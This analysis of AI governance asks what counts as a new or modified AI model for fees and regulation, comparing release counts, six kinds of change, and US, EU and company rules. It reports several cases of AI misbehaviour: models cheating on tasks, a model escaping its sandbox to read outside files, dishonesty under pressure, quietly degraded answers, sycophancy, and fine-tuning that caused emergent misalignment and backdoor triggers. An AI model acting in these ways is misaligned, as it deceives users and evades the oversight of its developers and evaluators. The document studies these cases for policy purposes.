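The FDA can tell a new product from a change to an old one partly because a drug's active ingredient stays the same for as long as the company sells the drug, and a laboratory can check what that ingredient is.

A neural network can be identified even more exactly than a drug, because a developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file that holds its weights, and the fingerprint changes if any weight does. An evaluator could use the fingerprint to confirm that the released version is the one it tested. But the fingerprint doesn't help decide whether two versions differ enough to need separate evaluations, because one more minute of training changes it as thoroughly as another year would.

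The FDA can sort drug changes into classes because chemists and doctors know roughly which differences matter. An injection reaches the bloodstream differently from a tablet, and a code stamped on the tablet has no effect on the patient. Much less is known about which changes to a model's weights matter. The closest equivalent to an active ingredient is probably the pretraining run a model descends from, which can be traced through the developer's records. Pretraining runs would be a fairly clear unit for charging fees, but a poor guide to risk if later training can give a model dangerous new abilities.

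Written descriptions of changes would work only partly for AI models. A developer can record its training data, method and duration, but it can't reliably predict how the training will change the model's behavior, as the FDA's case of the hospital alarm illustrates. For medical devices, the FDA limits this problem by tying each device to an intended use. The alarm software needed a new submission because its manufacturer wanted to advertise a new ability. A general-purpose model has no comparably narrow use, and no developer would advertise that an update had made its model better at helping someone build a weapon. An evaluator would have to test for that ability whether or not the developer mentioned it.

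Penalties for misclassification don't depend on the product, so Congress could write them for AI as easily as it did for drugs. If a company or its affiliates owe fees, the FDA won't accept a new application from the company until they have all been paid. If a company wrongly bundles drugs in one application, the FDA only asks for the fees the company should have paid. That is probably enough, since reviewers can see the extra drug in the application.

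An AI evaluator would have more trouble with updates that a developer called minor and never submitted. If the evaluator discovered such an update with probability *q* and then charged only the normal fee *F*, the developer would save (1 − *q*)*F* on average by not submitting it. To remove that advantage, the law would have to impose an extra penalty of at least *F*(1 − *q*)/*q*, or $8 million for a $2 million fee and a one-in-five chance of discovery. The penalty would have to be larger if the developer also wanted to avoid the delay or a bad result.

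## What do AI developers release, and which changes alter a model's risks?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 55 new text models in the year to December 5, 2026, or about one a week. Only four began a new generation. The others were point releases, cheaper versions and specialized variants. OpenAI also updated existing models at least nine times without renaming them.

### Counting a year of releases

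The count includes each newly named model that can answer general questions in text. Each model counts once, on the date of its first release, so a preview isn't counted again when the final version appears. The count excludes models built mainly for images, video, speech, music, robotics or search. It also excludes OpenAI's "Pro" models, because they mostly give an existing model more computation.

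The dates come mainly from the companies' own notes: OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and *Model Release Notes* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and Google's Gemini API changelog (2026). Dates for recent weeks come from copies of those notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) and *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

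| Type of release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of a new generation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Point release or successor of a top model | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Smaller, cheaper or faster version | 12 | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| Specialized or restricted variant | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 15 | 55 |

The four releases that began a new generation were GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and offered it only to selected organizations. It doesn't appear in the release notes for Anthropic's app, so a regulator who relied on those notes would have missed it.

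Some of the sorting is debatable. Developers rarely publish a model's size, so the "smaller" row relies on prices and descriptions, and it includes cheaper models that are also point releases. A generation here means a new whole number or a new class of model, which isn't the same as a model family. Outsiders can't count families reliably because developers seldom disclose which pretraining run a model came from.

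The total depends heavily on the rule:

| What counts as a release | Total |
|---|---|
| The first model of each generation | 4 |
| Those, plus point releases and successors of top models | 16 |
| Each company's launch days, however many models it launched | 43 |
| Each name, but with paired Fable and Mythos models counted once | 52 |
| Each name | 55 |
| Each name, plus two Pro models and nine unnamed updates | 66 |

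Even the last figure omits checkpoints that companies kept internal and models that customers fine-tuned. It also counts a model as one release if its developer withdraws it and later restores it. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch in June and restored it on July 1.

### Updates without a new name

OpenAI offers outside programmers whatever model ChatGPT currently uses under the name "chat-latest", and it swaps the model behind that name from time to time. It made at least seven updates during the year, counting both those swaps and announced changes to ChatGPT's models. It also twice repaired the part of a model that processes images.

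Most of these updates were meant to be minor. In March, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". According to Releasebot, on October 29 it made GPT-6 less flattering for ChatGPT users who were on the Free or Go plan or not signed in, while the main GPT-6 model stayed the same for Plus and Pro subscribers. Two people using "GPT-6" could therefore get different behavior.

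Google can change the model a customer uses without releasing a new one. When it retires a model, it often sends requests for the old name to a newer model. From December 15, for example, a program that requests Gemini 4 Argon will get Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released four weeks after Argon.

An evaluator needs to know what lies behind each of these changes. Six kinds matter most, and one release can combine several.

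### A new pretraining run

A new pretraining run replaces the base, the model on which all later training builds. This is probably the change most likely to bring new abilities, but a model's name may not show whether it has happened. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 has a new base, while GPT-5 was released without a fully retrained one.

Mythos Preview was probably newly pretrained too, since Anthropic treated it as a new class of model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers a supply of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public for that reason.

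On at least one measure, though, the same model behaved better than older ones. Anthropic tested how often its models cheated on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. When the models were told not to cheat, the rate was 3.8% for Mythos Preview, 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6, according to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the test results. So a new model can be more dangerous if people misuse it but less likely to misbehave on its own.

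### A point release on the same base

Many point releases keep the same base model and add more reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. The added training can change behavior a great deal, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and the model became so flattering that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release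 process and released the update anyway.

In a smaller case in June 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its o4-mini model to improve the length of its answers, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content (OpenAI). In both cases, the model's name stayed the same and the developer was trying to change something fairly harmless.

A model with a new version number doesn't necessarily behave better, either. Mythos 5.1, which may or may not share a base model with Mythos 5, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false.

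### A smaller model distilled from a larger one

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Developers don't often say which of their cheaper models they made this way, so evidence about cheaper models in general has to stand in for evidence about distillation.

A cheaper model is usually less capable than the best model available at the time. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was much weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 was older and had a lower version number. If a larger model has passed a test for a dangerous ability, a smaller model trained on its outputs will probably pass too.

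That reasoning gives less assurance when the larger model failed the test, because cheaper models catch up quickly. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, at 40% of the price, and said it performed at the same level on most work. "Most work" may not include the most dangerous tasks, but an evaluator couldn't assume that Opus 5.5 was safe just because it was cheaper. A low price also lets more people use the model's abilities.

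Good behavior may not carry over to a smaller model either, because the smaller model has its own training and can have different safeguards. In the cheating test, Sonnet 4.6 did better than the larger Opus 4.6, so size alone doesn't determine which model behaves better.

### A customer's fine-tune

Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data. A customer may want the model to write in a company's style or handle a particular type of code. The developer may never see a list of what changed.

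*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions that didn't involve code. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

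The training data didn't mention enslaving anyone, so a reviewer who read it would have expected little besides bad code. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger could have missed the problem.

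These experiments changed how a model tended to behave, but they don't show that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples gives a model a dangerous skill it lacked. The experiments also used questions chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

It is hard to tell how much fine-tuning customers do. Google stopped offering it through its Gemini API in May 2025, while OpenAI was still adding fine-tuning methods for GPT-4.1 that June. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, which anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune without asking Google.

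### Unchanged weights with new tools or more computation

A developer can change what a model does without further training by connecting it to new tools, letting it work longer on each answer, or altering the safeguards around it. These changes leave the weights and their digital fingerprint the same.

Developers often add tools to a model after its release. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, and five weeks later gave it a computer-use tool. An evaluator who tested the model in May would have learned little about its ability to operate a computer.

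How much a tool helps depends on the model. When Anthropic let two models keep notes in files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. If that holds for other tasks, a developer can't test a new tool on an older model and assume the result applies to a newer one.

More computation doesn't always improve a model's performance. Anthropic's models have an "effort" setting that controls how much reasoning they do before answering. On Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum effort, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

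These two measurements from 2026 show that settings and tools affect performance. Both used harmless tasks, a card game and a vending business, so they don't show how much extra computation would help someone planning a cyberattack. They suggest that an evaluator should try several settings, since the highest one may not reveal the most about what a model can do.

Developers can also change how much computation a model uses by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time for GPT-5.2's faster settings and unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on February 4, more than three weeks later. The reduction probably made the model slightly less capable, but an accidental increase could make a model more capable than the version an evaluator had tested.

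Safeguards can affect a model's risks as much as training does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic was willing to offer Fable 5 to the public because it passes certain requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a restricted group.

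Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch but kept the model's name and number. At first, the model gave worse answers to some questions about AI research without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic had it openly refuse such questions or pass them to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

Some changes at this level are trivial. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said the weights were unchanged. An evaluator could reasonably ignore that change unless speed affected the risk, as it might in an automated cyberattack.

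### A checkpoint used inside the company

A model has its capabilities before it goes on sale. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI must have had a model with roughly those abilities before the launch, while it was testing the model and preparing the release.

Keeping a checkpoint inside the company prevents the public from misusing it, but employees or thieves still could, and the model could still misbehave on the company's own computers. Testing also carries some risk. During external testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

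The public has much less evidence about internal checkpoints than about released models. Developers publish results for the version they release, and sometimes for selected earlier ones, so outsiders usually can't tell when during training an ability or unwanted behavior appeared. The example of Mythos Preview shows only that a model can be too dangerous for general release and still be useful to its developer.

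### Which releases get a published assessment

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, behavior and safeguards. Anthropic's cards covered at least seven of the 16 names in its count, and probably more. The seven are Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Some releases share a card, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. OpenAI published no separate card for o3-pro in 2025 and referred readers to o3's, because both used the same underlying model. That is sensible for most tests, but o3-pro reasons for longer, so o3's results might have understated what o3-pro could do.

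A card can also change after release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on April 23, 2026, and added it to its API a day later. It then updated the card to describe the extra safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

Unnamed updates get much less attention. OpenAI announced most of the year's nine unnamed updates in a few sentences each, without mentioning a new safety assessment. When it fixed image processing in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it advised customers who worked with images to rerun their own evaluations. OpenAI may well have tested each update internally, but outsiders can't check those tests.

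Google's API notes describe each model's features and price, but for text models they mostly don't mention safety tests. Google may publish assessments elsewhere, so the notes don't show how many of its 15 models had one. A specialized variant that is more willing to help with hacking needs its own assessment, even if its weights are close to those of the ordinary version. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive cybersecurity, called "Cyber Permissive", which only approved users can get.

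### How much a version number tells

Version numbers are a poor guide to changes in risk. They are most useful for comparing general ability within one developer's line of models. For example, when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default, the score on a 2025 math competition rose from 65.4 to 81.2, according to Quartz (2026).

The size of the change in version number is less informative. Sonnet 4.6 was followed by Sonnet 5, a new whole number, but neither produced a working exploit in Anthropic's test of whether models could attack software, and Sonnet 5 was only slightly better at getting partway. GPT-5.5 had a new base model, yet its version number rose by only a decimal.

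A higher version number doesn't predict whether a model's behavior will improve or worsen. The updates to GPT-4o and o4-mini made their behavior worse without changing the version number, and Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the version before it.

These are mostly cases that a developer noticed and chose to publish, so they can't show how often a small update changes a model's risks. Most of OpenAI's unnamed updates concerned tone or formatting, and most were probably harmless. But an evaluator that skipped them all would not have tested the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

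A description of what the developer changed would be more useful than the number. It could list new training, new tools, and any changes to safeguards or to who can use the model. But it wouldn't always be enough to predict a change's effects, since OpenAI knew what it had changed in GPT-4o and still didn't foresee the result.

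## How do laws and company policies define a new AI model?

California's and New York's frontier AI laws cover models above a computing threshold but don't define a new model. Each large developer decides for itself when it has changed a model enough to require another public report. The European Union counts everything a company builds on one pretraining run as the same model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have mostly promised to reassess a model when its abilities rise noticeably.

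Lawmakers and companies wrote their definitions of a new model to trigger reports and safety assessments, which can work with a vaguer definition than a fee can. The definitions rely on five kinds of evidence: how much computation went into the model, which pretraining run it came from, how the developer deploys it, what it can do, and the developer's own view of the change. Most combine two or more.

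### How much computation went into it

SB 53, California's 2025 law, applies to foundation models, meaning models with broad training data and general output that people can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" once its training uses more than 10^26 operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate (2026) used almost identical wording in its amendment to the state's RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Rep. Jay Obernolte in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, counts operations similarly.

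Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 9.5 × 10^25, is just under the threshold. A point release that adds another 10^25 operations brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the law covers the update even if the model changed very little. Every later version will also be above the threshold, so the threshold can't be used to distinguish one covered model from the next.

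The European Union uses computation to measure a change to a model, but only when someone other than the original provider makes the change. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a legal threshold instead. For models with "systemic risk", the most heavily regulated class, that threshold is 10^25 operations, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24.

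Fine-tuning rarely comes close to the EU's compute threshold. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated questions with only 6,000 training examples. If each example had 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model had a trillion parameters, one pass through the data would take about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The EU threshold is about 185,000 times higher.

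California's legislature passed a bill with a similar threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The final version would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

AI companies once scheduled their own tests by "effective compute", the number of operations used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first safety framework, in 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's early policy used a fourfold rise, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold rise. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would have required six rounds of testing, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tested after a set number of months of fine-tuning,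 since a model can improve with little extra computation.

The spread between those multiples suggests that nobody knew the right one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize the legal threshold on the same grounds, noting that no research shows models above 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Their main example of a model that a computing threshold misses is OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, which almost certainly fell below 10^26 but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The larger o1 model also did better when it had longer to think, which training computation doesn't measure.

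The threshold will also cover more harmless models over time, because computing is getting cheaper and ordinary models well behind the frontier will eventually pass 10^26. The FRONTIER Act would address this by letting the Commerce Department raise the threshold, which it would have to review at least every two years. The department couldn't lower it, so a small but dangerous model would stay outside the law.

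Only the developer has reliable figures for the computation used to train a model, and even an honest developer may not know what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to produce artificial training data, a run that failed and had to restart, or an experimental method that didn't work. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes the first of these. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't expressly address any of the three, so two companies could report different totals for the same work. California's definition of a frontier model may improve, because the state's Department of Technology must begin reviewing it annually by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

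### Which pretraining run it came from

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same life cycle and doesn't create a new model.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to make a safety determination before training a covered model, but only if it was "not a derivative model", according to LegiPlex's summary.

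A test based on lineage misses every change made after pretraining. It would have counted GPT-4o as the same model after the April 2025 update that made it sycophantic, and it would do the same for a point release that raised a model's hacking ability from mediocre to good. This weakness has probably grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that developers used to spend about 1% of their training computation on the stages after pretraining, and that outside observers put the figure at 10% to 20% by mid-2025. If more of a model's ability now comes from those stages, its pretraining run is a poorer guide to what it can do.

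Conversely, a developer that pretrains a small, cheap model from scratch has made a new model under this test, even if the company's existing models can do everything the small one can.

The developer again holds the information, since a model's name often doesn't reveal whether it has a new base. But an auditor with access to the training logs could establish which pretraining run a model came from without judging how much the model had changed. Distilled models are harder to classify. A small model trained from scratch on a larger one's outputs seems to have its own pretraining run, while one made by trimming the larger model and retraining what remains arguably doesn't.

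The EU in effect decides what counts as one model separately from when to reassess it, so a family of models can be treated as one model and still be assessed more than once. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date, and the EU's Code of Practice, described below, calls for updated risk reports when a model changes.

### How the developer deploys it

The July U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act would require a public report when a developer deploys a frontier model that is new or includes a "substantial modification". The bill defines that term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a feature. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria.

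This definition leaves a gap. A developer could retrain a model and release the new weights under the same name, with the same features, to the same customers. The model may behave very differently, but the developer could reasonably say that it hasn't made a substantial modification because it still deploys the model in the same way.

The sponsors may not have intended this. Elsewhere, the bill's method for counting training computation refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining is a kind of substantial modification. A regulator could also decide that the retrained version was "new", a word the bill doesn't define. The 180-day rules might settle the matter, though they would have to stay within the definition Congress passed.

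The bill's three examples closely match a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, in which OpenAI promised to reassess a model after a significant change in deployment, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding major features. OpenAI had separate triggers for new frontier models and for updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law mirror existing industry practice. The FRONTIER Act seems to have borrowed only part of an industry policy, and it omits the part about retrained models.

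The bill could require a report for some harmless changes, such as releasing the weights of a model that is weaker than others already free to download. The condition that a change must make a risk assessment necessary should exclude most trivial features. But it is somewhat circular, because a developer that sees no need for an assessment will also conclude that it hasn't made a substantial modification.

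Deployment is the easiest of the five kinds of evidence for outsiders to check. A new tool usually appears in the release notes, and anyone can see whether a model's weights are available. Restricted releases are harder to follow. If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the bill would let it delay its public report, provided the Commerce Department gets the report when it deploys the model. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview might have qualified for this delay.

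A company's internal use of a model doesn't count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act or either state law. All three instead require large developers to send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover the company's internal use as a whole, so no one has to decide which checkpoint is a new model.

### What it can do

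The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, comes closest to measuring the changes that people worry about. Companies that follow it submit a report to the EU's AI Office on each model with systemic risk, and agree to update the report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools or extra computation that materially changes the model's capabilities or behavior. A company that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. Companies must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

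The code has a shortcut for models that resemble one the company has already assessed. A new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- it doesn't create materially different ways for serious harm to happen
- it scores no higher than the earlier model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, allowing for measurement error
- the company knows of no difference in design, behavior or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk

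Such a model does not need the outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for. Many smaller, cheaper models would be likely candidates for this exemption.

Company policies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered point releases and distilled models only if their capabilities rose unexpectedly. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for an assessment before the first outside release of a frontier model, and another for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. It promised a risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report.

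Under all of these definitions, someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Quick tests help, but they detect only the abilities they measure. A model with a hidden trigger, like some in the experiments by Betley and colleagues, could match its predecessor on every score. Policies that refer only to capability also miss changes in behavior. The flattering version of GPT-4o was no more capable than the version it replaced in any way that mattered for safety, so a test of capability alone would not have flagged it. The Code of Practice avoids this gap by including a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

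A capability test can also be too sensitive. If a company measures general performance, a model that has become much better at school mathematics might trigger a full assessment of biological and cyber risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Developers run most of the tests and hold most of the results, so this is a serious problem for any rule that relies on their findings. It is less serious if an outside evaluator can run the quick tests on every version, because then the developer can't avoid the result by not testing.

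### What the developer thinks of the change

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

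SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. New York's RAISE Act requires the same explanation, but "in detail". The governor signed the amended New York act on March 27, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

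Letting developers write the test has advantages, because they know what they changed and can revise the test as training methods develop. Publishing the test also lets outsiders hold the company to it. SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. At least one developer, Anthropic, said when explaining its compliance with SB 53 that it favored requiring developers to update their system cards after a substantial modification.

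The approach fails when the developer misjudges a change. OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update was minor and would presumably have said so in good faith. That mistake would have had no consequences under SB 53, because the law's risk reports concern catastrophes, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer could also make an honest mistake about a change in a model's knowledge of biology.

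A cautious company might report changes that turn out to be harmless, though few seem likely to. The bigger problem is that two companies can make the same change and lawfully reach different conclusions about whether it creates a new model.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report for a substantially modified model, but they have no published test for what counts as one, because only large developers have to write a framework that explains the term. California's yearly review may not help, since "substantially modified" isn't among the three definitions the law lists for review. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If the first frameworks count only major changes as substantial, other states may well do the same.

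Customers who fine-tune a model mostly fall outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the RAISE Act, says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That list doesn't mention companies that retrain those models, but the act covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach its threshold, and a customer's fine-tuning would use far less.

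### Why the newer federal bills need a better definition

A vague definition of a new model matters less when the law only requires a report. If a developer wrongly decides that an update is minor under SB 53, the public doesn't get the report, whereas the same mistake under a licensing law would put an unapproved model on the market.

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet federal safety standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills on these points but don't give the bills' definitions of a new or modified model.

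The SAFE AI Act would need a particularly careful definition of a new model, because its evaluators would also test models before internal deployment. If "internal deployment" included every checkpoint that employees try out, evaluators could have to test dozens of versions for each model released to the public. If it meant only wide use within the company, a few researchers could still run a very capable model before anyone outside had tested it.

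One part of the SAFE AI Act avoids the problem. CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. These limits would apply to the company's work as a whole, however it divided that work into models.

Developers might also have to follow several definitions at once. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the original FRONTIER Act aims to override closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but none of the newer bills would override stronger state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from June, would cover only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws impose some duties on any company that trains a frontier model. A start-up could therefore have to report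 its first model to California but have no duties under the federal act.

### The same six changes under each rule

The table shows whether each of the six kinds of change from the previous section would require a new or updated report or assessment under these rules. The entries are for a large developer whose original model is over the relevant threshold. The row for the EU guidelines instead shows whether the change would result in a new model or a new provider.

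| Rule | New pretraining run | Point release on the same base | Smaller distilled model | Customer's fine-tune | New tools or more computation | Internal checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | If the developer finds it substantial | If over 10^26 | Usually no | If the developer finds it substantial | Regular summary of internal risks |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yes | Unclear | If over 10^26 | No, but first offering fine-tuning may count | If significant and in need of a risk assessment | Regular summary of internal risks |
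| EU guidelines (2025) | Yes | No | Unclear | If over a third of the original computation | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | If it undermines the safety case | If it has systemic risk, with less testing if similarly safe | Only if the customer becomes a provider | If it undermines the safety case | Lighter tests during development |
| OpenAI (2025) | Yes | If capability rises unexpectedly | If capability rises unexpectedly | No, but first offering fine-tuning may count | If earlier reports no longer apply | For agents that greatly extend the frontier |
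| Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes | If meaningfully more capable | If it is a new frontier model | No | Unclear | For some AI research abilities |
| Anthropic (2026) | If significantly more capable | If significantly more capable | If significantly more capable | No | In the next regular report | In the regular report, if the risk is significant |

The rules differ most on point releases and smaller models, which made up 41 of the 55 releases in the year to December 2026. Depending on the rule, a point release counts as the same model, counts as a different model, or is classified by its developer. The rules are most consistent on new pretraining runs, which are rare.

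No rule calls for an assessment of each customer's fine-tuned model. This is understandable, since a popular service could have thousands of them, and a developer can instead do a single assessment of the risks of offering fine-tuning. But that assessment has to anticipate what customers will do, and a customer's training data may reveal little about how the resulting model will behave.

The answers for the two state laws also depend on how much of a teacher model's computation counts toward a model trained on its outputs, which the laws do not specify. A developer may have used far fewer than 10^26 operations to train a small model on the outputs of a teacher that took far more. If none of the teacher's computation counts, the developer may not have to report on the small model, even if it is nearly as capable as the teacher.

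### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers should stop trying to define a new model. They point out that developers make models by fine-tuning existing ones, combining them and adding software to them. A strict definition would require a disclosure after every small adjustment. A looser one would have to specify which changes matter, but nobody is sure which technical features make a model dangerous.

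They would have the law apply to companies instead. Their illustrative wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between those disclosures, it would also have to report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new tool.

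The argument rests partly on a contrast between drugs and banking. According to the argument, US law regulates individual drugs because drug development is slow and a drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it has shipped. In banking, a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, because a developer can change a model's tools or safeguards while millions of people are using it. But the contrast is a little too simple, since drug companies keep changing how they make their products, and the FDA has detailed rules for those changes.

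Regulating companies would also cover dangers that have little to do with any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run many small models together, none of which would reach a computing threshold alone.

The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's spending together with that of its affiliates, to prevent a company from staying under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

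A harder objection is that cheap models from smaller companies may become dangerous too. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a spending threshold would not cover its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. This is a persuasive argument for regulating those companies, but it leaves the smaller ones uncovered.

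Their scheme doesn't fully solve the problem of classifying changes either. The developer will, at least at first, decide which decisions are "major" and which gains are "substantial". SB 53 requires much the same judgment, though their scheme doesn't use the word "model". Regular disclosures reduce the damage from a wrong answer, because a change that the company wrongly considered minor should appear in the next one. But at its recent pace OpenAI would release about 12 named models between two half-yearly reports, and a report could arrive months after a dangerous release, too late to prevent it.

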